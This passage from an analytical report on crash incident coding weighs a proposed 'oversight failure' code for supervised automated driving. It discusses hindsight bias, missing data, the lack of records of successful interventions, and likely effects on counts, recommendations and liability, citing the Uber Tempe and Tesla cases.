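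The five sub-codes cover much of this, so the objection is weak against a completed record. It is much stronger against the headline "oversight failure" on its own, which readers could easily take to mean that the supervisor failed. It also applies to some extent to the organisation question. The answer "No, nobody checked" moves the blame from an operator to a manager, and the code doesn't record why the manager didn't check. Finding out why would take a full investigation.

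People who worry about reckless drivers object that if the record lists a weak attention check next to a driver who was drunk, the driver's lawyer will cite the check. But the conduct field keeps the drinking in the record, and aviation shows that a scheme can cover both. Shappell and colleagues write that aircrews must be held accountable for their actions, and their coders found violations in 23% of the accidents they coded. On commuter and air-taxi flights, violations were strongly associated with fatal accidents, with an odds ratio of about three. Leaving out misconduct would therefore make the records less useful for both prevention and justice. A lawyer may still cite the attention check, and a court can decide how much it matters.

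Hindsight is a harder problem, because after a death almost any company looks as though it should have checked more. Macrae reports that Uber's cars had driven the Tempe circuit about 50,000 times. Many of those trips must have had some of the weaknesses that Macrae identifies, yet none killed a pedestrian. Police calculated that Herzberg would have been clear of the car if she had walked another 2.1 feet, and the same weaknesses might then have gone unrecorded.

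The foreseeability test already limits hindsight bias by excluding evidence from after the event. Coders could also apply the questions to near misses, or answer the organisation question from a file that leaves out the outcome. None of this removes the bias completely, but "driver inattention" is open to it too, since a two-second glance looks far worse when someone has died.

Press reports also rarely contain the facts a coder needs. Paeth and colleagues consider such uncertainty unavoidable in AI incident records and favour methods that mark which causes are known and which are only likely. The mistake about street lighting in the Tempe analysis is a good reason to do so. A coder could enter "unknown" at first and revise the record when an official report appears. Most incidents will never have such a report, so the code would be informative for the few that are investigated and mostly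 "unknown" for the rest. Many "unknown" entries would at least show regulators which facts they should require companies to report.

The most serious limitation is that incident records omit most of the times a supervisor did step in, so they can't show how often supervisors fail. With 100 failures, the failure rate is 50% if there were also 100 successful corrections and about 0.1% if there were 100,000. The AI Incident Database accepts near misses, such as Uber cars running red lights, but news reports seldom cover a driver who brakes in time.

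Without this information, even a striking pattern among the failures can mislead. Suppose that in 60 of 100 oversight failures nobody had checked the supervisor's attention:

| Share of all supervised miles without checks | Failures per 1% of miles, without checks | Failures per 1% of miles, with checks |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 3.0 | 0.5 |

If 60% of all supervised driving went unchecked, checks made no visible difference, but if only 20% did, the same incident records mean that failures were six times as common without checks. A regulator would need figures on supervised miles, and preferably logs of successful interventions, before concluding that checks work. The code doesn't provide these figures, but it can show which supervisory arrangements to compare.

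### Effects on counts, recommendations and liability

There is strong evidence that the available categories and coding rules change counts. NHTSA's single-answer rule helped produce the 94% figure for drivers, and AI incident databases count under software some Tesla crashes that NTSB attributed partly to drivers. An oversight-failure code would by definition produce a new total. The evidence that it would reveal more organisational causes is only moderate, because the upper levels of HFACS stayed almost empty when coders could use only what investigators had already found.

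The evidence about recommendations is weaker. Stanton and colleagues drew up 21 possible recommendations from their AcciMap, ranging from international testing standards to keeping phones in the glovebox. The list shows what a broad method can suggest, but not what an agency would adopt. *What you find is not always what you fix* (Lundberg et al., 2010) points out that biases and the circumstances of an investigation can lead to remedies that don't address the causes found.

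The NTSB's Tempe report put the operator's inattention first among the causes but addressed every recommendation to an organisation or a government, which shows that the headline cause need not determine the remedy. A new code would therefore add least where investigators already write long reports. It could matter more for the many crashes that are reported to regulators only as totals, because regulators can't respond to a pattern that the totals don't show.

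There is only weak evidence that a different code would change liability. The wording experiments moved readers' judgements by several percentage points, but jurors hear far more than a short article, and a court has to apply its own legal test whatever a database contains. The Key Largo jurors divided the fault between the driver and Tesla without an incident code. A code might affect liability indirectly by making earlier failures easier to find. Lawyers could cite those failures to argue that a manufacturer had been warned, if a judge found them similar enough to admit. Tesla objected to jurors hearing about other Autopilot crashes, which suggests that it thought such evidence could hurt its case.
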